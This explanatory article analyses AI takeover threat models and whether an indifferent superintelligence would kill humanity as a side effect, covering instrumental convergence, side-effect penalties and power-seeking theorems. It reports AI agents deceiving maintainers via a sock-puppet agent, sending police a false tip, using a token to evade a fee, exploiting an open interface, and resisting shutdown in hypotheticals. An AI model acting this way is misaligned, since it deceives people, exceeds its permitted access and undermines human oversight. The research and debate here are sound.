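# Human extinction as a side effect of superintelligent AI, and whether people could escape it

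## What the question asks and what it assumes

Human extinction as a side effect of superintelligent AI is a hypothetical disaster in which an AI far more capable than humanity kills everyone on Earth without aiming to. The AI pursues a goal unrelated to people, builds machinery on an enormous scale to achieve it, and makes the planet unlivable in the process.

Suppose an AI's goal is to carry out as many computations as possible, and it already controls the world and has robots to build whatever it designs. It might cover the land with power plants and data centers as fast as the robots can build them. Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat, so enough of them would make the surface too hot for people. Alternatively, an AI willing to wait might cool the planet toward absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy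 at a lower temperature, at least in theory, so the AI could get more computation out of the same fuel. People would die in either case, even though their deaths wouldn't help the AI.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer by the volunteers and specialists of AISafety.info, lists both outcomes and adds that an AI might capture all of the sun's energy or take the planets apart for raw materials. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once speculated that an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

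### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering and strategy. The chess program Stockfish doesn't qualify, because it beats any human at chess but can't do other intellectual work. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in chip design, persuasion and war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the best-known recent book on the danger, use a stricter definition. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes them as meaning an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". An AI could outdo the best human engineer without outdoing eight billion people who can work together, but people arguing about who would win a conflict often switch between the two definitions.

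Saying that such an AI "wants" something is shorthand for how it behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, regardless of what happens inside the program.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, used the example of a robot whose only final goal is to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. It would adopt these instrumental goals without being given them, because they help it play chess.

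An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers intended. Developers often try to make an AI helpful by reinforcing answers that get a thumbs-up from users. Soares pointed out in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that flattery gets a thumbs-up too, so the training data may not settle whether the AI should learn to help or to flatter. An AI that has learned to flatter can look much like a helpful one during training.

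*Indifference* means giving no weight to whether humans live or die, which is different from wanting them dead. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, relays Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will, yet people destroy their habitat because they want the land. The harm to the orangutans is a *side effect*, neither the aim of clearing the forest nor a means to it. The example doesn't quite illustrate indifference, because most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, and some pay to protect them. An indifferent AI would be more like a builder who pours a foundation over soil bacteria and would not move it an inch to save them. If sparing people takes few resources, whether an AI has a very small concern for them or none may decide whether anyone lives.

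*Takeover* means that AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against the will of humans. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture on takeover by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. He said that after a takeover AI systems would "call the shots", and Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping them as an audience member would of stopping the US military.

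*Extinction* means the death of every human. It is worse than mass death, and it differs from losing control over the future, which could happen with everybody still alive. Some sources define extinction more loosely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. That rule would count humanity as extinct even if 4,000 people survived in a mountain shelter and might have descendants.

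### Three questions that people run together

The claim that AI will kill everyone contains at least three questions. Would a misaligned AI gain control of the world? Would its use of that control kill everyone who stayed where they were? And could anyone get away, by fighting back, hiding or leaving the Earth? The chance of extinction by this route is a product:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(lethal use, given takeover) × P(nobody gets away, given both)

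If the three factors are given invented values of 10%, 50% and 90%, their product is 4.5%. Someone who comes to think takeover is half as likely as before should halve the total, but has no new information about the second and third factors.

Much of the published disagreement concerns only the first factor. Kraus faults Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving three matters open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would manage to overthrow humanity, and what the world will do before anyone builds a superintelligence. All three bear on whether a takeover happens, so a reader could agree with Kraus on each and still believe that a takeover would leave nobody alive. The forecasters in the tournament questioned the other two factors. One participant wrote that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone, and others noted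 that many people already live in remote and harsh places that an AI's nuclear or biological attack might miss. AISafety.info replies with an argument about industry that keeps growing after the attack is over. The forecasters' point is fair when applied to weapons but has less force against that kind of growth.

Other writers separate the steps, but in different places. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyze an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers both the AI's motives and humanity's means of survival. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, split what they call the extinction doctrine into loss of control and the claim that an out-of-control superintelligence is incompatible with human life. They also describe a rival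 "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without ending civilization. These adherents mostly reject the extinction argument at an earlier step, so the question of side effects does not arise for them.

The discussion below assumes that a misaligned superintelligence has gained control, and considers what then happens to the planet and whether anyone survives. This is a large assumption, and it rules out most of the ways to escape extinction that AISafety.info lists: people might never build a superintelligence, or they might align it, control it so that it never attempts a takeover, or stop an attempt partway through. One other possibility on the list remains, that the AI ends up caring a little about people, perhaps because of some deal.

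Assuming this much is reasonable because some of the later questions have firmer answers than whether takeover happens, even though they concern a more distant situation. Whether takeover happens depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, on security at a handful of companies and on what governments do, and the evidence on all of these changes from month to month. One of the later questions is how hot the Earth gets when machines release a given amount of heat, and the answer to that stays the same.

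A takeover could also kill people in ways unrelated to changes in the planet. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes deaths in the struggle for power, deaths from the industrial expansion that follows, and deaths that the AI actively wants. Deaths as a side effect come mainly from the expansion, and the post's examples include boiling the oceans and taking the biosphere apart for energy and material.

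### How the idea developed

The fear that machines might end humanity is older than the argument about side effects. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines might eventually learn to improve their own intelligence, and that each gain would make further gains possible until the machines were far more intelligent than people. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of the possible "physical extinction of the human race" if people could neither prevent nor confine such a development. Neither idea explains why a machine would do harm if nobody had given it a harmful goal.

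Omohundro offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in late 2007 and published in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The drive to acquire resources matters most here. Omohundro said in the talk that space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and that an AI has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He ended the talk by calling for people to design such systems carefully and build human values into them, and did not predict disaster.

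Yudkowsky (2008) gave the argument its most quoted line the same year, in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI neither hates nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Read literally, this describes an AI that uses people as material, which is not quite a side effect. Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) emphasized energy instead. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they argued that human survival requires scarce resources that AIs may have other uses for. An AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, which would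 make human survival unlikely.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, judged it the most detailed case for one particular danger from AI, though GiveWell did not endorse all of its arguments. Other books followed, including Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017 and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019.

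In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Three chapters tell the story of a fictional AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. On the podcast Soares said that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

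In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that a broad range of AI designs *could* cause extinction, and said they did not see it as their job to predict what would happen. By 2025 the claim had become that AI *will* cause extinction, at least for AI of the present kind. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature, and the review's objections about the likelihood of takeover are reasonable. The review offers much less, for or against, on what a successful takeover would do to the planet.

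### Where things stood in December 2026

Hiscott noted that by September 2025 AI systems could draft legal briefs, solve advanced mathematics problems and diagnose illness as well as an expert. They also sometimes work around people who stand in their way. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and helped persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

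Christiano told that story in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells reported that he opened them by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He was more guarded about deaths, saying that many people would quite likely die during the transition, or soon afterward if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies racing to build such systems, but he was speaking for himself. His view has changed a lot since the Dwarkesh Podcast's earlier *Paul Christiano* episode, when he gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Others expect slower progress.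 Amadori and colleagues (2025) quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate, made with 95% confidence, that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away. Supporters of the replacement doctrine also expect slower progress, and some of them foresee only partial automation of human work.

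## Killing as an aim, as a means and as a side effect

A misaligned superintelligence in control of the world might kill people as an aim, a means or a side effect. The killing is an *aim* if human death is one of the AI's final goals. It is a *means* if the deaths help the AI achieve some other goal, for example by removing people who could switch it off or build a rival. It is a *side effect* if the AI's plan causes the deaths but would work just as well if people somehow survived.

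We can tell whether a killing is an aim, a means or a side effect by asking what the killer would lose if a miracle kept everybody alive and unhurt while the rest of the plan went ahead. An AI that wanted people dead would have failed. An AI that attacked people to stop them from building a rival would still face that threat, and would have a reason to try again. An AI that boiled the oceans to run more computers would have lost nothing. Philosophers who write about war use much the same test to tell two bomber pilots apart. One needs civilians to die so that the enemy will surrender, and the other destroys a weapons factory knowing that the civilians next door will die too.

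The phrase "instrumental side effect" is easy to misread because it refers to two different events. If an AI cools the planet to get more computation from its fuel, the cooling is instrumental, and the deaths it causes are a side effect because they add nothing to the computation.

Killing as an aim need not involve hatred. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI might develop preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training. For instance, it might rewire everyone's brains so that they approve of the AI, which counts as death under the post's definition if the victims would consider it as bad as dying.

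Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects even a wholly indifferent AI to kill everyone, partly as a side effect and partly as a means. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors would let the Earth freeze, and the deaths would be a side effect because they wouldn't help it collect light. The AI might also kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could threaten it. Soares thinks it would find taking people apart easier than monitoring them all well enough to prevent this. Paul Christiano replied under the post that the threat hardly matters to a very powerful AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another commenter proposed assigning several AI police officers to every human, which would take few resources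 compared with feeding that person.

If Christiano is right, killing as a means is mainly a danger from weaker AIs. An AI with barely enough power to win might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it can't otherwise be sure of them. It might also hold back to keep human allies for a while, as the fatalities post points out. A superintelligence with factories across the solar system would be less likely to kill as a means, because it would have little to fear from anyone, but more likely to kill as a side effect, because its factories could do far more damage to the Earth.

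### Hard cases

Engineers who dam a river and flood a village need the valley under water, but they don't need the villagers to die. The dam would work just as well if everyone left, so any drownings are a side effect. Dam builders normally move the villagers out first. This takes money and time, and they do it because they care at least somewhat whether the villagers live.

When farmers clear a habitat, most of the animals die as a side effect, like the orangutans, but some deer survive and eat the crops. A farmer who shoots those deer is using their deaths as a means of protecting the harvest. People who survived the first years of an AI's expansion could be in the same position as the deer if they raided its power plants or merely lived where it wanted to build. The fatalities post lists killing people who "mildly get in the way" among the deaths from industrial expansion. By the miracle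 test those killings are a means, though the AI would lose little by giving them up.

Suppose an AI wants to build on the site of a city, and moving the inhabitants would delay it by a week. It might pour concrete over the occupied streets, or it might kill the inhabitants first so that its machines have a clear site. The deaths under the concrete are a side effect, because the AI's plan would work just as well if those people somehow survived. Killing people to clear the site is a means. In both cases, people die because the AI won't wait a week. An AI that cared even slightly more about the inhabitants than about avoiding the delay would do neither. The test identifies the part that deaths play in a plan, but whether the AI would go ahead also depends on what it would give up by avoiding them.

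Sparing people can require a lot from an AI even when their deaths would only be a side effect. Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning the Earth in particular into a giant data center. It would have no use for anyone's death, but it couldn't satisfy its goal by building somewhere else. To spare everyone, it would have to house them off the planet or leave part of the Earth unconverted. Taking people apart for their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's well-known line, is killing as a means, because anyone who survived would still have the atoms the AI wanted.

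### A well-meant goal that suffocates people

An AI could also kill everyone while pursuing a goal that people gave it. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines asking an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The AI develops a catalyst that quickly restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. The deaths are a side effect because they do not help the AI restore the oceans.

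A quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen is too small a loss for Russell's story. Air at sea level would then contain about as much oxygen as air at 2,400 meters does now, an elevation between those of Mexico City and Bogotá. The reaction would have to use up about half the oxygen before sea level became harder to live at than the highest town on Earth. A larger loss would fix the example without changing Russell's point that the request covered the oceans and left out the air. The AI would still be misaligned in the sense used here, because the people who asked for healthy oceans also intended to survive.

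### Defining side effects formally

Amodei, Olah and colleagues named avoiding negative side effects as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of their examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their explanation that an objective covering only one part of the agent's surroundings can amount to "indifference over other aspects of the environment." An objective that leaves out vases gives them a weight of zero, so a robot that follows it will break any number of them if that saves time.

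Developers can't list everything that an AI shouldn't damage. Turner describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. His method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalizes an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. In place of the plain reward for its task, the agent maximizes

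R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] ÷ [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action under consideration, ∅ means doing nothing, and R(s, a) is the reward for the assigned task. The designer also picks other goals, called auxiliary goals, numbered by i. Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, ∅) measures the same thing if the agent did nothing first. The vertical bars make every difference positive, and Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the second sum expresses the total change as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. The designer sets λ (lambda) to decide how heavily the penalty counts.

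In the example of the robot and the credit card, suppose the two auxiliary goals are handing the card to its owner and closing the window. If the robot stands still, it could still score 10 on each. The straight route across the room earns a task reward of 1 but sends the card under the fridge, which cuts the first score to 2 and doesn't affect the second. The total change is 8 out of 20, or 0.4. A detour around the card changes neither score but earns 0.9 because it is slower. If the penalty weight λ is 1, the straight route is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot takes the detour. But if λ is 0.2, the straight route is worth 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so the robot takes it and kicks the card under the fridge.

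The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the robot could seize control of the whole building and raise both of its auxiliary scores from 10 to 50. The total change of 80, divided by the original total of 20, would give a penalty of 4 with λ at 1, far more than the reward for crossing the room. In principle, AUP therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

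Turner found that the auxiliary goals could be random. In small grid worlds (simple test environments made of squares), an agent that kept its ability to pursue goals unrelated to what people wanted still behaved cautiously. His explanation is that serious damage hinders many goals at once. Paint spilled on a factory floor, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. In later experiments, AUP reduced side effects without making the agent worse at its task in larger environments based on the Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules.

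Applying AUP to a superintelligence raises problems that the grid worlds don't. AUP measures changes in the agent's abilities, so people matter only as far as they affect those abilities. The robot above could step on a cat without any penalty, because neither auxiliary goal involves the cat. A superintelligence might likewise be able to kill everyone and remain almost as good at its auxiliary goals. Adding goals that depend on living people would help, but the designers would then again have to list the things they care about.

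Developers would also have to get the penalty into the AI, and training that failed to give it the right goal might fail to give it the right penalty too. Turner wrote that his approach doesn't reliably prevent AI agents from seeking power. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

Turner's work explains why side effects can be worse than other mistakes. Designers who notice that a factory robot has the wrong goal can correct the goal at once, but the equipment it has already broken stays broken. Turner models this as a game between a human and an AI that learns its real objective only later, so the AI does best by keeping many options open until then. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the AI's goal.

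### Claude on real websites

Present AI systems cause side effects on a far smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions that the company's AI, Claude, took on real websites. In one test, Claude had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a made-up tip about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and several other actions, but didn't mention submitting forms.

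Anthropic believes that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, misinforming the police was a side effect. In another case, Claude was helping a researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Getting around the fee was a means of getting the data.

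These cases show that an AI can pursue an ordinary task through actions that nobody thought to forbid, but they don't show how often this happens. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases are also weak evidence about a superintelligence. The tip was flagged as spam, and Claude was doing roughly what it had been asked to do, whereas a takeover would require an AI to pursue a goal against determined human opposition.

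An assessment Anthropic published in September bears more directly on indifference. It examined more serious incidents, in which Claude took offensive actions during hacking exercises. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The model seems to have given that harm too little weight, but it may have given it some, since the models tried to stop the task in some of the original incidents.

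### What would prevent each kind of killing

An AI that wants people dead will look for them in their bunkers, and will stop only if its goal changes or it wants something else more. An AI that kills as a means has no reason to continue once people stop being a threat or an obstacle, so people might survive through deals or alliances, or because the AI is overwhelmingly strong. An AI that kills as a side effect doesn't search for anyone, but the heat or cold it causes still reaches the bunkers. It would spare people if it cared about them slightly more than about what it would lose by sparing them.

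*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an extremely weak wish to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but would probably do little to prevent deaths from the struggle for power or from an active wish to kill. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI gives human survival a millionth of the weight it gives everything else. It will spare people if that takes a billionth of its resources, but not if killing them raises its chance of winning control from 90% to 91%, because it values that percentage point ten thousand times as much as their survival. It also won't spare them if it has an active wish for their deaths that is a thousand times stronger than its wish to keep them alive.

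An AI with a slight wish to save people might also do so without saving the Earth. It could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, which, according to the post, would probably use fewer resources than leaving the planet intact.

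## The argument that indifference leads to extinction

The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone has five premises:

1. The AI has at least one goal that more matter and energy would serve.
2. It can obtain more matter and energy.
3. The matter and energy within its reach include what keeps people alive.
4. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and most uses of those resources would push the Earth out of that range.
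5. Nothing in the AI's goals or surroundings outweighs what it would gain by using them.

If all five premises are true, the people who stay where they are die. The argument leaves open whether anyone could hide or leave. Premise 2 nearly follows from the assumption of a takeover, since an AI that already controls the world and has robots to build with can obtain more matter and energy, but the other four premises need a defense.

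### Soares's post

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for people who suspect that an AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone. One reason he gives for why it wouldn't is that living things store energy, which is why animals eat them, and an AI could burn them as fuel. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square meter of sunlight supplies in a day. That is about right, since living things on land hold roughly 130 megajoules per square meter on average, and sunlight delivers about 16 megajoules per square meter a day. But the total gain would be small, because burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as the sun sends to the Earth in a little over a day.

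Such a small amount could still make a difference to an AI in a hurry. Soares imagines one that wants to reach as many galaxies as possible before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range, so every day saved at the start would matter to it.

People often object that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and that an AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that the AI can take the biosphere as well as the asteroids and the sunlight, and that the biosphere is worth taking if it yields more energy than the AI spends collecting it. The reply holds for an AI that gives no weight at all to people, because such an AI has no reason to give up even a small gain.

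Others point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares thinks this is partly because nobody can yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful than a cow, and he expects the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. By analogy, being useful would protect people only until the AI could build something more useful from the same resources, though being liked could protect them for longer.

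Readers asked Soares whether an AI might like people slightly. He answered that the post explains only why an *utterly* indifferent AI would kill people. He considers it a separate question whether an AI would be that indifferent, and he believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Christiano replied that total indifference is possible, but he thinks people are more likely to die because AIs are fighting each other.

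Soares therefore says little about premise 5 in the post. He also assumes premise 1 without argument, positing an AI whose goals "can be better achieved with more resources."

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school's funding depends on test scores, its teachers may drill pupils for the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of what the pupils know. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) put forward a related but more drastic claim, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that humanity will go extinct if an AI pursues virtually any goal specification to the extreme.

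This is the weak version of the law, because it applies only in the limit of unlimited optimization. Somebody could accept it and still expect that no real AI will come anywhere near the limit. A quantitative version would have to estimate how much optimization it takes to kill everyone, and how the amount varies from goal to goal. The authors don't attempt this, and they take no position on whether even the weak version is true. They do set out a typical argument for it, which has four assumptions:

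- **People can't state their values exactly.** Concepts such as "human", "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI told to maximize the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiles.
- **A goal that is slightly wrong gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings.** It can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
- **Enough disruption kills everyone.** People depend on their bodies and their environment. They would also object to changes that they could survive, which might give the AI a reason to remove them first.
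- **Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI.** It could work through people and institutions, build tools or copies of itself, break the mechanism that restricts it, or do something that nobody foresaw.

The authors illustrate the last assumption with a robot that is ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could rub out the chalk, persuade a person to act for it, or build a helper that nobody has told to stay inside.

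The assumption about imprecise values is questionable, because an AI given an imprecise statement of human values could still care about humans. If its idea of what a human is were slightly wrong, it might still keep alive beings that anyone would recognize as people. The philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. Such an AI is strictly speaking misaligned, but harmless. Small errors become fatal only if the AI pushes them to the extreme, which the weak version of the law assumes it does.

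Kovarik and colleagues think the law would be hard to test. They compare the problem to testing whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't answer that, however accurate it is in other ways. A model that could test the argument for extinction would likewise have to include everything the argument depends on. It couldn't contain a ready-made action labeled "harm". The AI would have to be able to take apart nearly anything in it, extinction would have to be a possible outcome, and the AI would need at least one of the ways around restrictions. The video game *Coast Runners* couldn't test the argument, because a player can crash the boat but can't cause human extinction.

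Each of these features makes the model harder to analyze. Researchers can find the best strategy in a simple game and prove that it is best, but they can't do this for anything that resembles the real world. Experiments would avoid the mathematics, but a realistic one might require building the AI that people are worried about. The paper concludes that present scientific methods might not reveal whether the danger of extinction from AI is real. It adds that researchers might still make progress by splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. One such part is premise 1, which both philosophers and computer scientists have worked on.

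### Goals that an AI could finish

Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to show that some goals give an AI no reason to gather resources. Building power plants would only delay the milk, and once the milk arrived, the AI would have nothing left to do.

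A small change to the goal can make it endless. If the AI instead tries to maximize the probability that the milk has arrived, it will never quite finish. One look at the doorstep might make it 99.99% sure, and a second camera might raise that to 99.999%. Covering the planet in cameras would raise it slightly more. It isn't obvious that such tiny increases serve the goal in any sense that matters. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that anyone who claims that resources help with nearly every goal must explain what it is to promote a goal, and he questions whether the existing accounts support the frightening conclusions.

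Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives several reasons to doubt that AIs would stop acquiring resources early. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI gave up, a competitor would carry on. This argument doesn't directly apply to an AI that has already taken over the world, because developers can't replace it, but it is relevant to which AIs take over. An AI that is content with one kilowatt has little reason to seize the world, so an AI that has seized it probably had a use for more energy. The inference isn't certain, because an AI might take control only to stop people from switching it off and want nothing further.

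Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the flag. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to the way the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn.

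In both examples, an AI persisted in pursuing a goal, but the task was over once it had the flag or reached checkmate. Neither case is evidence of whether an AI would keep accumulating resources after it had succeeded.

One possible safeguard is to design an AI to be lazy, so that it accepts any result that is good enough. Yudkowsky replies that such an AI might build a tireless AI to serve it, just as the laziest option for a person might be to create energetic genies. The lazy AI's goal permits this, since the tireless AI's results would also be good enough, but once the goal is met, the lazy AI has no reason to prefer this to doing nothing. It would also have to make sure that the tireless AI shared its goals, which is the problem that human developers failed to solve.

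His best reply is that training may produce an AI with many goals at once. If one goal in a hundred can always be served slightly better with a little more energy, that goal is enough to make the AI want to enclose the sun. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each of a hundred goals independently has a 95% chance of being one the AI can finish. The chance that it can finish all hundred is then only 0.6%. The chances might not be independent, though, since training that produces one such goal may well produce others. The same reasoning also gives people some hope, because an AI with a hundred goals is more likely than an AI with one to have a goal that involves keeping people alive. Christiano made a similar point in his reply to Soares. He wrote that minds seem to form preferences in a messy way, and that he knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident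 it wouldn't care about people at all.

An AI that cared mostly about the next ten years could be more dangerous to life on Earth than one that planned for the next billion. A short-sighted AI wouldn't start projects that take centuries, and one that cared only about the next hour would have no use for a Dyson swarm, the cloud of solar collectors that could capture most of the sun's light. But Christiano lists strong impatience among the reasons an AI might kill people, since an impatient AI wouldn't want to delay its expansion for their sake.

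### AIs that change their own goals

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence designed by humans would end up inert. His example is an AI that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. It scores 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they aren't, where n is the number of moves it has made. From a position two moves short of the solution, the best score it can get by moving tiles is 98. If it can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every arrangement scores infinity, it will do that instead of moving any tiles, because no sequence of moves can score higher. Menezes reasons that a superintelligence could eventually get past any protection its designers put on the rule.

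Menezes's conclusion doesn't cover AIs that arise through an evolutionary process, because the ones that stop trying to persist die out and the others remain. It also doesn't cover the period in which an AI is more intelligent than people but can't yet rewrite its own goal. The better the designers protect the goal, the longer this period lasts, so he concludes, paradoxically, that protecting the goal makes the AI more dangerous. Even if he is right that the AI would eventually stop, everyone might be dead by then.

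The puzzle example has a more basic problem. Before the AI rewrites its rule, it has to judge whether rewriting would be a good idea. If it judges by its current rule, rewriting looks bad, because the tiles stay out of order and the score is below zero. This is why Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged among the things that help with almost any goal. Menezes's conclusion fits an AI whose goal is a high number in its memory, whatever happens to the tiles. Even that AI might not be harmless. Kovarik and colleagues point out that an AI that has seized control of its own reward might transform the Earth to ensure its long-term survival, or to run many copies of itself at high speed. This would benefit an AI that collects reward every second, since more seconds would mean more reward, but not one whose reward is already permanently infinite.

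An AI's goals might also drift. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be good at choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals. Someone who loses interest in the piano and stops practicing isn't neglecting a goal she still has. But Gallow finds that in many simple decisions an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because keeping them lets it trust its later self to choose what it wants now. Drifting goals wouldn't necessarily make people safer. If an AI controlled the world for a thousand years and changed its goals every year, it could do permanent damage in a single year with an expansive goal.

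### What Turner's theorems prove

Another way to test premise 1 is to ask what share of possible goals would give an AI a reason to seek power. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stand forever on one of two spots. It cares only about which of these three endings it reaches, and they are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Shutting down is worth 3 points in two of the six possible orders, and one of the spots is worth 3 points in the other four. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the best choice in two-thirds of the orders, even though the agent was not given a goal of surviving. If the room had 99 spots, avoiding shutdown would be the best choice in 99% of the possible orders.

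Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves among states and collects a reward in each one. Suppose the options that action A opens up include a copy of every option that action B opens up, with only the names of the states changed. Take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If neither set of options can be reached by other routes, A is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments as B. An agent that has shut down has no options left, so staying on is optimal under most reward functions in such models.

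They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

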